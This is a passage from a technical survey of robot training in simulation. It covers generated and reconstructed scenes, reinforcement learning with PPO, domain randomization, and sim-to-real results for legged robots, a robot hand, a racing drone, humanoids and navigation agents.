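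The stability test is also loose for small objects. An object fails if it moves more than 20 centimetres or turns more than 8 degrees within 120 simulation steps, so a pen holder could slide 15 centimetres across the desk and still pass. As in EmbodiedGen V2, a vision-language model estimates the masses. The physics critic tests the room's stability using these estimates and can't check their accuracy.

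Xia and colleagues then trained policies using only SAGE's data. One simulated robot had to put a mug in a bowl, which is similar to the pen task but leaves much more room for error. Another had to drive to a table, pick up a drinks can, and carry it to a desk. A motion planner with complete knowledge of each scene produced the demonstrations, and the team discarded its failures. This left more than 28,000 demonstrations with 264 objects for the mug task, and nearly 50,000 across 50 scenes for the can task. The policies learned to imitate these demonstrations from camera images.

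Success rates rose as the team added demonstrations along with more objects or scenes. In three unseen scenes, each with 90 random starting arrangements, the final policies succeeded 50.0% of the time with the mug and 46.0% with the can. These rates were close to those of the planner they learned from, which succeeded only 57.7% and 52.8% of the time. Much of the remaining failure may therefore be due to a weak planner rather than poor scenes.

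The team also built two simplified versions of its system to imitate SceneWeaver and Holodeck. Policies trained on data from these versions, with the same numbers of scenes and demonstrations for the can task, succeeded in 14.4% and 13.1% of trials in SAGE's scenes. The policy trained on SAGE's data also did better in the simplified versions' scenes, succeeding in 39.1% and 24.7% of trials.

This is good evidence that how developers build training scenes matters, but it does not show how much the physics critic contributed. Both simplified versions also used library objects instead of generated ones, so the greater variety of generated objects could account for part of the difference. All the tests were in simulation, and Xia and colleagues leave real robots to future work.

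### A whole room from Marble

World Labs' Marble generates a room as a single scene instead of assembling it from objects. The developer then has to do most of the work of making it fit for simulation. According to World Labs' *Exporting from Marble*, free accounts can generate worlds but can't export them, so the developer needs a paid plan.

In NVIDIA's worked example with the Marble kitchen, a conversion program turns the splat into USD, the format that Isaac Sim uses. The developer then moves the splat until the kitchen floor lies on the ground plane.

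To set the scale, the developer places a one-metre cube in the kitchen and enlarges the room until the cabinets and stove look right beside it. In the example, this means doubling the room's size. The developer judges by eye, so the result is approximate. If the correct factor were 2.2, a worktop that should be 90 centimetres high would be about 82. The developer then levels the room using the wall tiles as a guide.

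When the developer turns on physics, the same cube lands on the ground plane but passes through the kitchen's splat. The developer therefore imports the collision mesh, rotates it by 90 degrees to match the splat, turns on collisions and hides the mesh. NVIDIA says the whole process takes hours, while manual modelling often takes weeks.

If Marble generated a pen holder on a desk, the holder would be as immovable as the kitchen's drawers. A robot could bump it with its gripper but never lift it. The holder's opening might also be sealed, because Marble's meshes are unreliable in areas the original images did not show well.

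A developer who wants a movable pen and holder must therefore add them separately. World Labs' *Scaling Robotic Simulation with Marble* (2025) describes researchers working this way. Abhishek Joshi used a kitchen from Marble but imported the robot, pan, boxes, microwave and rubbish bin from other tools. Joshi steered the robot through a task in the MuJoCo simulator, then used the graphics program Blender to render the recording against the splat.

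World Labs says Marble cut the time spent preparing environments by more than 90% and improved transfer to real robots, but gives no transfer measurements. It lists working doors and drawers among the researchers' plans. In this workflow, the Marble scene serves the same purpose as the background in EmbodiedGen V2, and the developer still has to find or generate everything the robot will handle.

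"Sim-ready" means different things to different developers. Ye and colleagues require working joints on anything with moving parts. EmbodiedGen V2's definition requires true scale, physical properties, information about how to use each object, and standard file formats, but does not mention joints. NVIDIA calls the imported Marble kitchen simulation-ready even though everything in it is fixed. A buyer needs to know which objects can move and where their physical properties came from.

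### Rebuilding a real room from images

Text-to-3D systems generate an imaginary room, such as a study. World Labs' Atlas can instead reconstruct a real one from photographs or video. In one demonstration, the company captured two large spaces with a phone and used 24 frames from each. Atlas can output the result as a point cloud, a set of positions in space, or as a splat.

Atlas fills in whatever the cameras missed. In World Labs' garden example, the model reproduces the garden from one photograph but invents the buildings around it. A second photograph determines how the cottage looks, and a third does the same for the main house. An invented building may not matter in a film, but a robot meant to work in a real study could learn to use a doorway that does not exist.

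World Labs reports an average error of 2.5% for Atlas across seven reconstruction benchmarks, compared with 2.9% for the next-best model, though Atlas did not have the lowest error on every benchmark. At one metre from the camera, a 2.5% error is about 2.5 centimetres. That is probably accurate enough for planning a route across a room, but it is a large fraction of the width of a pen holder. The effect depends on whether neighbouring points share the same error. If they do, the holder would be slightly out of place but keep its shape. The benchmarks cover only points visible in the input images, so they do not measure the accuracy of the parts Atlas fills in.

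A splat or point cloud of a real holder does not show how much it weighs. World Labs, whose system for reconstructing robot tasks came from SceniX, acknowledges that an object's shape, weight and friction may be uncertain even when the object is available to study. After rebuilding a task as a simulation, its engineers therefore send the same sequence of commands to the real robot and the simulated one, without letting either correct itself, and compare how the objects move.

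If the simulated holder were too light, it would slide further than the real one under the same push, and the engineers could correct it. But errors can cancel out, because a holder with too little mass and too much friction may slide like the real one. World Labs presents the comparisons as paired videos and does not report how far the simulated and real objects diverged. The method also needs a real pen, holder and robot for each new task, whereas generating a world from a sentence does not.

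## How robots learn in simulation to walk, fly and handle objects in the hand

Policies trained in simulation have guided a four-legged robot up a mountain, beaten champion drone pilots and turned the faces of a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. Their simulated worlds were much plainer than a generated, furnished room, and some contained only bare slopes and steps. Developers trained these policies with variations of the same method, which they still use to train humanoid robots in 2026.

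### Thousands of robots and one reward

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a walking policy on 4,096 copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot made by ANYbotics, all simulated on one graphics card. Fifty times a second, the policy receives each robot's speed, tilt, joint angles and joint speeds, its previous action, and 108 measurements of the height of the ground around it. It then outputs a target angle for every joint, and a simple controller converts the targets into motor torques.

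The reward is a weighted sum of nine terms. One of the main terms pays the robot for moving at the velocity it has been told to:

exp(−‖v* − v‖² / 0.25)

Here v* is the commanded horizontal velocity and v is the actual one. A robot told to walk at 1 metre per second scores 1 at that speed, 0.37 at half that speed and 0.02 if it stands still. Other terms penalise bouncing, high torques, jerky commands and knocks to the knees or shins. The reward doesn't specify a gait, but the policy always learned to trot. It sometimes dragged a leg until the team adjusted the reward weights.

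Each robot starts on easy ground, because an untrained policy would learn very little from a staircase, where the robot would fall at once. A program builds the terrain from simple rules in 8-metre squares, which are flat, sloped, rough, stepped or strewn with blocks. A robot that walks out of its square moves to a harder one. If it covers less than half the distance its commanded speed requires, it goes back to an easier one. The steps grow from 5 to 20 centimetres and the slopes from flat to 25 degrees.

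Every 24 steps, or about half a second of simulated time, the robots together produce 98,304 samples and the learning algorithm updates the policy. All 1,500 updates take less than 20 minutes. In that time, each robot practises for 12 simulated minutes, which adds up to 34 days across all the robots.

Adding robots helps only up to a point. If the number of samples per update stays the same, each robot contributes a shorter stretch of movement, and learning suffers when these are too short to show what an action led to. Larger batches take longer to collect and eventually become repetitive. Rudin and colleagues found that 2,048 to 4,096 robots gave the best compromise.

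### How PPO changes the policy

This example uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a learning algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO trains the policy alongside a second neural network, the critic, which predicts the robot's expected return from its current situation. An action's advantage, A, measures how much better or worse the action turned out than the critic predicted. Training should make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

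The danger is in changing too much at once. The samples come from the old policy, so they say little about how a very different policy would behave. PPO limits the change by maximising this objective:

L(θ) = E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)]

The policy's parameters are θ, and E averages over the batch. The ratio ρ is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With ε set to 0.2, the clip function replaces any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8.

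Suppose that lifting a foot higher had an advantage of +2. If the new policy made this action twice as likely, ρA would be 4, but the clipped value would be only 2.4. PPO uses the smaller number, so raising the probability by more than 20% doesn't increase the objective any further. Now suppose the advantage was −2, and an update driven by other samples doubled the action's probability. The smaller number is then the unclipped −4, so lowering the probability again still increases the objective.

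Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε set to 0.2. Without the clip, the average was −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task.

PPO needs a fresh batch for every update, so it depends on the cheap experience that a simulator supplies.

### A teacher that sees the full state

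A simulator contains the exact friction under each foot, but a real robot has no sensor for it. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, made use of this difference by training two policies. The teacher learns by reinforcement learning and receives the terrain's shape, the contact forces and the friction. The student receives only what the real robot can measure with its joint sensors and a motion sensor in its body, and it learns by imitating the teacher. Its training minimises this error:

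(ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)²

The teacher's action is ā, and l̄ is its compressed description of the terrain and contacts. The student's versions are a and l. The student has to infer l from recent sensor readings. For instance, a foot that stops short of its target may have hit a step. During this stage the student controls the simulated robot while the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each situation, so the student also learns to recover from its own errors.

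When Lee and colleagues trained the student's network directly by reinforcement learning, it didn't learn to walk in a reasonable time. The survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) traces the two-stage method to an earlier one called "learning by cheating".

A simpler version needs no separate teacher. Only the policy runs on the real robot, so developers can give the critic the full state and restrict the policy to realistic observations. OpenAI's robot hand, the Swift racing drone and several recent humanoids all learned this way.

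### Randomizing the simulator and measuring the robot

No simulator has exactly the right friction, masses and motor strengths. Domain randomization deals with this by looking for a policy that works well over a range of values:

maximise over θ: E_{λ∼P}[J(π_θ, λ)]

Here λ is a list of simulator settings, P is the distribution the developer draws them from, and J(π_θ, λ) is the policy's expected return in a simulator with those settings. Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated ANYmal a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25. They also added sensor noise based on measurements of the real robot and pushed each simulated robot every ten seconds, changing its speed by up to 1 metre per second in each horizontal direction. Wider ranges are more likely to include the real values but make the task harder to learn.

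System identification takes the opposite approach and measures the real robot in order to set the simulator:

λ* = argmin over λ of Σ ‖q_real − q_sim(λ)‖²

The developer sends the same commands to the real and simulated robots, then picks the simulation settings that bring the two recordings of joint positions closest together, as World Labs does when it rebuilds a real task. A robot's body needs this only once, because it stays the same wherever the robot works.

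Sometimes no choice of simulator settings is good enough. In OpenAI's simulated hand, the last two joints of each finger bent by about the same amount, while in the real hand one joint bent before the other. The engineers had to add a tendon and pulleys to the simulated fingers. ANYmal's motors drive the joints through springs, which are hard to describe with equations, so Rudin and colleagues used a neural network to predict the torque that each command would produce.

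Developers usually combine the two methods. They measure what they can and randomize what remains uncertain.

### A Rubik's cube in a robot hand

OpenAI used the most extensive randomization. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a five-fingered hand to turn the top face of a cube and to flip the whole cube over. Conventional software calculated the moves needed to solve the puzzle, so the policy only had to carry them out without dropping the cube.

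The simulated cube had 26 pieces, and its physics only roughly matched a real cube's. The team relied instead on automatic domain randomization, which starts with one simulator set to the measured values. A program repeatedly sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and tests the policy, then widens the range if the policy does well and narrows it if the policy does badly. By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams and its width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres.

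Training ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. This gave about 13,000 years of simulated experience, although the team kept changing the simulator and the network. The researchers then tested each policy on the real hand ten times. A full scramble took 43 successful moves, and scrambling a solved cube is as hard for the hand as solving a scrambled one.

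| Training | How the system sensed the cube's faces | Average successful moves | Half scramble completed | Full scramble completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

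The 20% figure is two successes in ten trials, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The best policy also had much more training than the one with hand-set ranges, so the table alone can't show how much the wider ranges helped. A fairer comparison comes from the simpler task of turning a plain block, where two policies trained for the same time. The one with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 successful turns in a row, while the one with hand-set ranges averaged 2.7.

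Through randomization, the policy also learned to adapt. In simulated tests, its first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds, and later flips in the same trial took about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the network's memory partway through, the flips slowed down again. The policy had apparently learned to infer the properties of the particular cube and hand it was using, much as ANYmal's student infers the terrain.

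Performance remained sensitive to changes in the equipment. An earlier OpenAI policy had averaged 18.8 successful turns of the block, but it averaged 4.0 when the team ran it again after modifying the hand and its surroundings.

### ANYmal on rough ground

Walking transferred more reliably. In 2020, Lee and colleagues used TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, to train ANYmal on rigid simulated hills, steps and stairs. The robot had no camera or laser scanner, but it crossed mud, snow, rubble and running water, none of which had appeared in training. It walked at 0.45 metres per second on moss and 0.34 in mud, while a conventional controller managed about 0.20 on each and failed in thick vegetation. In an underground DARPA competition, the policy controlled two robots through four 60-minute missions without a failure.

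Lee and colleagues concluded that simulating the full variety of the physical world "may not be necessary". A likely reason is that many hazards affect the robot in similar ways. Mud, a loose board and a hidden step all leave a foot somewhere other than where the policy directed it, and simulated steps, slips and pushes had repeatedly exposed the policy to this error. Using the same policy, the robot could climb 13.4-centimetre steps while carrying 10 kilograms, a load it had never carried in simulation.

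Lee and colleagues' robot couldn't see, however, and they note that it would walk off a cliff if told to. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues gave ANYmal the height of the ground and cut the training time to under 20 minutes, from the 12 hours they reported for the 2020 policy. In simulation, their robot climbed 20-centimetre stairs almost every time at 0.75 metres per second. They had to limit the real robot to 0.6 metres per second because the terrain map it built from laser scans contained too many errors. The real robot could still use stairs, so the simulation of its legs and motors was accurate enough, and the main difficulty was perceiving the ground.

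*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) addressed the problem of faulty terrain maps. In simulation, the teacher received the true terrain, while the student received a map with noise, errors and gaps. The student, which had a memory, learned to use the map when it agreed with what the robot sensed through its legs, and to rely on the leg sensing when it didn't. This matters in snow, for example, where the map may show a solid surface above where the feet come to rest.

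In tests with ten attempts at each height, the robot reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres, whereas with the 2020 policy it began to struggle at 20. It walked at 1.2 metres per second on flat ground, twice as fast as with the 2020 policy. It completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike in Switzerland in 78 minutes, close to the 76 minutes a hiking planner suggests for people. It didn't fall, and it stopped only for battery changes and to have a detached shoe fixed. The hike was a single run, but Miki and colleagues also report no falls in any of their other outdoor, underground and urban deployments.

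Quadruped robots have become much faster. According to *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026), a single policy now gets a robot over stairs, hurdles, gaps, stepping stones and fallen branches using only its onboard sensors. The robot briefly reaches 6 metres per second during drops.

### The Swift racing drone

A racing drone flies close to its physical limits, where small simulator errors matter more. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a drone called Swift to fly a 75-metre lap through seven gates. The policy receives the drone's estimated position, speed and orientation, the positions of the next gate's four corners, and its own previous action. It outputs the total thrust and how fast to rotate about each axis. During training, it earns reward for moving towards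 the next gate, controlling the drone smoothly and keeping the gate in the camera's view, and it is penalised for crashing.

The team trained the policy using PPO with 100 simulated drones for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes. It then corrected the simulator with data from the real drone instead of randomizing the drone's physics. The team flew the drone for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system recorded its true position, and used the data to model the errors in the drone's estimates of its own movement and the forces missing from the simulator. It added both models to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

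Swift raced three human champions, who had each practised on the track for a week. It won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent and four from hitting a gate. Swift reacts in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot, but its camera delivers a quarter as many frames per second as the pilots' cameras.

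For this task, using data from real flights worked better than randomization. In simulated tests with realistic flight physics or sensing errors, Swift completed the course, while a policy trained with randomization couldn't finish a single lap. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because only Swift had data from real flights, so they gave the other methods the same model of the sensing errors. Those methods improved, but Swift was still the only one to finish reliably.

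This precision ties Swift to its track, because the team fitted the simulator to that one course. The system that finds the gates in the camera images can also fail if the lighting changes.

### Humanoids in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on humanoids trains a policy, called a whole-body tracker, to copy human movement. The tracker receives a recorded or live human motion, adapted to the robot's proportions, and moves the joints to match it while keeping the robot balanced. *HuMiT* (2026) describes a typical reward, whose terms compare the position, orientation and speed of each body part with the reference motion. These terms have the same exponential form as ANYmal's velocity reward.

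Cao, Zhao and colleagues at Amazon (2026) scaled up this recipe in *Holosoma-Tracker*. They used PPO to train a tracker for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, on 262,144 simulated robots. Each of 64 graphics processors ran 4,096 robots, the same number per processor that Rudin and colleagues used in 2021. Training took 6,000 processor-hours, or about four days. The team randomized friction, masses, joint calibration and pushes, but the ground was only slightly uneven.

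The variety came from about 850 hours of human motion data. A large part of this data, 142,220 recorded movements by 522 actors, became public through NVIDIA's tracker *SONIC* (2025).

Cao and colleagues compared the real robot with its reference on four movement sequences. Its body parts were within 29 millimetres of their targets on average, relative to the pelvis, much as the simulator had predicted. But by the end of a sequence, the robot stood 1.15 metres from where it should have been, much farther than the simulator had predicted. A second version of the tracker, which received the robot's position from motion-capture cameras, cut the final error to 6 centimetres.

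The team also had four people steer the robot through three tasks using a headset and wearable trackers. The robot succeeded in 72.6% of attempts to kneel and pick up a can, 77.2% of attempts to sort objects with both hands, and 85.2% of attempts to put cans on stacks. Throughout, it carried 4.5 kilograms of equipment that had not been part of its training. These figures measure the person and the policy together, since the person identified the objects and decided what to do.

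Other trackers have given similar results. *Humanoid-GPT* (2026) reports that a real G1 performed four dances that were not used in training about as accurately as in simulation. *MimicAll* (2026) trains one policy to control 4,096 different bodies from 16 families of humanoid. In simulation, the policy kept following unfamiliar motions for 30 seconds in 98.3% of trials with bodies from its training set and 93.5% with new variants.

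PPO may not remain the standard method. Cao and colleagues also trained their tracker with SuperMimic, which learns a model of how the robot moves and uses it to calculate directly how the policy should change. SuperMimic took less than 1% of the processor time that PPO did, and its policy followed everyday motions more closely. On a broader set of 2,500 motions, however, its policy completed 84.9%, while the PPO policy completed 90.3%.

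### Why these skills transferred

Engineers can model a robot's body more accurately than an unfamiliar kitchen. They know the length and weight of its parts, and they can run its motors as often as they like to measure its other properties. This modeling is central to *ZEST* (2026), a paper on athletic skills for the Atlas humanoid and the four-legged Spot. *ZEST* profiles the torque limits in Atlas's ankles and tests how the actuator model affects transfer from simulation to the real robot.

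These tasks also tend to involve few contacts. A flying drone touches only air, and a walking robot mostly touches the ground with its feet. Rudin and colleagues simulated contact only for ANYmal's feet, shins, knees and base. The Rubik's cube task is the exception, because several fingers press on a cube whose pieces also rub against one another. That task needed by far the most training and had the weakest results.

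Humanoids show a similar pattern. On the set of 2,500 motions, Cao and colleagues' PPO tracker completed 96.3% of everyday movements but only 18.9% of movements on the ground, where more of the body tends to touch the floor. The best of the other trackers completed 32.3% of the ground movements. Contact may not fully explain the gap. Low postures were also rare in the training data, and the same tracker completed 78.3% of the ground movements in another test.

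Finally, the surroundings reach these policies as a few numbers or not at all.

| System | What the policy receives about its surroundings | What developers varied in training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hand, 2019 | The cube's position, orientation and face angles | Size, mass, friction, gravity, sensor noise |
| ANYmal, 2020 | Nothing except what it feels through its body | Terrain shape, friction, outside forces |
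| ANYmal, 2021 | 108 ground heights | Terrain shape, friction, pushes, sensor noise |
| ANYmal, 2022 | Ground heights from an unreliable map | Terrain shape, errors in the map |
| Swift, 2023 | The positions of the next gate's corners | Starting points, then measured errors in sensing and flight |
| Amazon's humanoid tracker, 2026 | Nothing except what it feels through its body | Human motions, friction, masses, pushes |

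None of these policies uses camera images. ANYmal's 2021 policy cannot distinguish a tiled kitchen floor from a bare concrete one if they are equally flat and slippery. Adding a generated kitchen to its training would therefore bring almost no gain, however realistic it looked. Simple programs already supply the slopes, steps and friction that matter. Generated or scanned places could still help if their ground has shapes that those programs miss, and Rudin and colleagues suggest training robots on scans of particular environments.

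OpenAI's robot hand used cameras, but a separate network estimated the cube's position and orientation from their images. The team trained this network entirely on rendered images with random lighting, materials and backgrounds. Without that variety, its average orientation error rose from 4 degrees in simulation to 129 degrees on real images. With it, the error rose only from 6.5 to 7.8 degrees. The training images had to be varied, but they didn't have to show a believable room.

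The simulated surroundings matter more when a robot has to find its own way through a building or decide what to pick up. *Zero-HLM* (2026) trains humanoids to walk and handle objects without real robot data, and relies on realistic reconstructions of scenes with working joints. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes a shift in simulation research from locomotion to manipulation. Its examples include GRAIL, an NVIDIA method that generates objects and scenes for humanoids to practise with.

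## Navigation and spatial reasoning learned in generated buildings

A robot looking for a mug must choose a doorway before it can see what lies beyond, so it has to rely on what it has learned about buildings in general, such as that mugs tend to be in kitchens and that a corridor usually leads to several rooms. A robot that practises in only one house can succeed by memorising it. Memorised routes are useless across thousands of houses, so the policy has to learn what the houses have in common. Varied layouts should therefore matter more for navigation than for flying or for walking, where a policy may need little more than the height of the ground. Navigation training can also use much simpler physics than training a robot to open a drawer.

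The usual test is object-goal navigation. The agent starts somewhere in an unfamiliar building, receives camera images and the name of a type of object, and must find an example and stop near it. Researchers report the success rate and often a second score, success weighted by path length (SPL), which penalises detours:

SPL = (1/N) Σ S_i · ℓ_i / max(p_i, ℓ_i)

N is the number of attempts, S_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ_i is the length of the shortest route and p_i is the length of the route the agent took. An agent that travels 20 metres to reach a mug 10 metres away scores 0.5 for that attempt.

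### ProcTHOR's 10,000 houses

Until 2022, navigation agents had few buildings to practise in. AI2-iTHOR offered 120 scenes designed by artists, and HM3D offered 1,000 scans of real buildings in which nothing could move. *ProcTHOR* (Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues, 2022) introduced a program that generates houses. Given a specification, such as one bedroom, one bathroom, a kitchen and a living room, the program draws an outline, divides it into rooms, adds doors, and furnishes the rooms from a library of 1,633 objects. Rules keep the results plausible by putting fridges against walls and chairs around dining tables. A workstation with four graphics cards produced 10,000 houses in an hour.

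Most of the navigation results below come from these rule-built houses, so they are evidence that varied layouts help, but not that newer generators such as Marble or EmbodiedGen V2 do.

Deitke and colleagues trained a simple policy in these houses and tested it in buildings from other sources. In RoboTHOR, a set of simulated apartments, it found the object in 55.0% of attempts without any training there. The previous best policy, which was trained in RoboTHOR, succeeded in 47.0%. Further training in RoboTHOR raised the new policy's rate to 65.2%.

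The team also trained policies on different numbers of houses, ending each policy's training when it succeeded in 80% of its training attempts. The table shows the policies' success rates in buildings they had never seen.

| Houses used in training | RoboTHOR | AI2-iTHOR | ArchitecTHOR (houses designed by artists) | HM3D (scans of real buildings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5% | 28.7% | 11.3% | 1.6% |
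| 100 | 20.9% | 42.0% | 18.6% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 | 33.1% | 53.0% | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 44.5% | 64.9% | 27.0% | 9.7% |

In RoboTHOR and AI2-iTHOR, every tenfold increase in houses added 11 to 13 percentage points, so each additional house helped much less as the total grew. In RoboTHOR, going from 10 to 100 houses added about 0.14 points per house, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 added about 0.001. The extra houses may still be worth generating, since 10,000 can be made in an hour.

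The results on HM3D are much weaker. A policy trained in 10,000 generated houses succeeded in only about 10% of attempts in scanned buildings, no better than one trained in 100 houses. A larger network reached only 13.2%. After further training on HM3D scans, that network succeeded 54.4% of the time and took more direct routes than the best rival entry, which succeeded 54.0% of the time. Adding more layouts did not make up for the other differences between ProcTHOR's houses and the scans, which include appearance.

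### SPOC and PoliFormer on real robots

In *SPOC*, Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023) generated about 200,000 ProcTHOR houses and filled them from a library of about 40,000 objects. They trained a policy to imitate a planner that used a complete map to compute the shortest path to each target. The policy had only camera images. The planner never had to search because it knew where each target was, but the policy still learned to look into rooms and turn back when the target wasn't there.

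Ehsani and colleagues also varied the number of houses while keeping the amount of practice fixed. They trained one policy on 1,000 episodes in each of 100 houses and another on 10 episodes in each of 10,000 houses, so both learned from 100,000 episodes. The policy trained in 100 houses succeeded in 43.5% of simulated tests, and the one trained in 10,000 houses succeeded in 57.0%. With about 200 test episodes, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. This is the clearest evidence that new layouts add something that more practice in the same layouts does not.

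*PoliFormer* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced imitation with reinforcement learning, using a version of PPO that runs across many machines. The policy trained in 150,000 ProcTHOR houses for four and a half days on 32 GPUs. It succeeded in 85.5% of tests on the benchmark where SPOC had reached 57.0%. Increasing SPOC's demonstrations to 2.3 million had raised its success rate only to 60.0%. Zeng and colleagues suspect that expert demonstrations contain too few examples of recovering from a mistake, whereas trial and error provides many.

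To save time, the team skipped most of the physics. When the robot moved, the simulator checked whether its body would hit anything along the way. If the path was clear, the simulator placed the robot directly at its destination. This and a similar shortcut for turning made the simulation about 40% faster.

Both teams then ran their policies on real robots, with no further training on real data.

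| Policy and robot | Objects found in simulation | Objects found in real buildings |
|---|---|---|
| SPOC on a Stretch | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| SPOC with an object detector on a Stretch | 85.0% | 83.3% |
| PoliFormer on a Stretch | 85.5% | 83.3% (18 attempts) |
| PoliFormer on a LoCoBot | 68.3% to 85.3%, depending on the benchmark | 80.0% (15 attempts) |

The real-world success rates are close to the simulated ones, but the tests were small. PoliFormer's 83.3% is 15 successes in 18 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from about 59% to 96%. A few starting points and targets also can't represent homes in general, and a few matching averages aren't enough to show whether simulated navigation scores predict real ones.

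SPOC's policy learned to search for objects better than it learned to recognise them, which limited its success. In simulation, giving the policy the exact location of any target in view raised its success rate from 55.0% to 85.0%. On the real robot, an ordinary object detector gave a similar improvement. Picking up objects transferred less well to the real robot. SPOC succeeded in 90.1% of simulated attempts but 46.7% of real ones, partly because the simulator counted any gripper position within 6 centimetres of the object as a successful grasp.

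PoliFormer's LoCoBot version trained in ProcTHOR's original 10,000 houses, and its results show that a better network can learn more from the same houses. In ArchitecTHOR, it found 68.3% of objects, while an earlier policy trained in the same houses for the same number of steps found 55.8%. On the real LoCoBot, PoliFormer succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and the earlier policy in 4.

A third policy in that comparison, Phone2Proc, was trained in simulated variations of the test building, made from a scan. It succeeded in 10 of the 15 attempts. PoliFormer succeeded in two more, which suggests that training in a wide variety of buildings can be a reasonable substitute when no scan exists. The difference is too small to show that variety works better than a copy of the right building.

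### Building worlds from an agent's failures

*From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) turns the idea of generating worlds where a policy fails into a procedure called WEDGE.

The procedure first runs an existing policy through a set of test episodes and records about 40 measurements of each, such as the number of rooms and the length of the route. A language model receives 15 successes and 15 failures and proposes features that might explain the difference, each written as a short Python function. One such feature is the blind-path ratio, the share of the shortest route that the agent must travel before the target comes into view. If the shortest route is 12 metres long and the target stays hidden for the first 9, the ratio is 0.75.

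Language models can produce plausible but false explanations, so WEDGE checks each feature against all the test episodes. It sorts the episodes by the feature and compares the policy's success rates in the bottom and top thirds. The rates must differ by at least 10 percentage points, and by at least 5 in episodes held back from the analysis. Adding the feature to those already accepted must also improve predictions of success.

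WEDGE then takes the feature with the largest gap and creates episodes with that feature by moving the target, changing the starting point or generating a new layout. The policy attempts each new episode five times, and WEDGE keeps only the episodes that the policy solves two or three times. The policy has little left to learn from episodes it nearly always solves, and it gets few successes to learn from when it nearly always fails. It trains on the remaining episodes, and the cycle can then repeat.

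Zhang and colleagues tried this with three agents. A policy already trained in ProcTHOR by reinforcement learning did worst when the target was hard to see from within its room. Uni-NaVid (a policy trained on HM3D scans) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google's general-purpose model) both did worst on routes with a high blind-path ratio.

The team compared WEDGE with two baselines that used the same amount of training material. One chose episodes at random, and the other chose episodes that had been hard for the agent, regardless of the reason.

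| Success rate | Before | Random episodes | Hard episodes | WEDGE, one round | WEDGE, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcTHOR-trained policy, in ProcTHOR | 82.1% | 82.3% | 82.4% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| Uni-NaVid, in ProcTHOR | 51.6% | 46.6% | 53.1% | 54.5% | 55.7% |
| Uni-NaVid, in HM3D | 69.2% | 67.1% | 69.0% | 71.4% | 73.4% |
| Gemini, in ProcTHOR | 41.0% | 40.7% | 41.8% | 43.7% | 44.3% |
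| Gemini, in HM3D | 57.9% | 58.0% | 60.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |

The comparison after one round is fairer because the second round adds more training material. After one round, WEDGE beat the hard episodes in all five rows, by 1.4 to 3.0 points. If the runs are treated as independent, only the gap in the first row is clearly larger than the sampling error. That row used 1,550 test episodes, while the Gemini rows used 300 each. WEDGE's lead across all five rows is more persuasive than any single gap.

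In the first row, the policy had already trained in ProcTHOR. Training on 668 more environments chosen at random added 0.2 points, while training on the same number chosen by WEDGE added 3.3. WEDGE made these environments by moving target objects within 2,400 houses, so they didn't need new floor plans. The final filter also helped, since training on all 4,215 candidate placements gave 84.4%, a point less than training on the 668 that passed it.

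New houses played a larger part for Uni-NaVid, but the evidence is mixed. In ProcTHOR, Uni-NaVid scored 49.2% after fine-tuning on suitable episodes from existing houses and 51.3% after fine-tuning on episodes from newly generated houses. Both scores were higher than with random episodes but lower than the 51.6% Uni-NaVid scored before fine-tuning. Only fine-tuning on the two sets together improved on the original policy. The combined set had 1,630 successful runs from existing episodes and 850 from generated ones, so its size may explain part of the advantage.

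Zhang and colleagues could not train Gemini because its weights are closed to outside developers. Instead, they had it attempt 400 practice episodes, picked one of its 64 successes, and added a few lines summarizing that run to its instructions.

The search for useful episodes took fairly little compute. One round took about one day on a graphics processor for the ProcTHOR-trained policy and two days for Uni-NaVid. A search not guided by a diagnosed weakness needed twice as many trials to find the same number of difficult target placements.

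None of the tests used a physical robot. The gains on HM3D show that the training carried over to scans of real buildings, but the agents still moved through those scans in simulation. Zhang and colleagues name real-world settings as a next step.

### Questions that a simulator can answer

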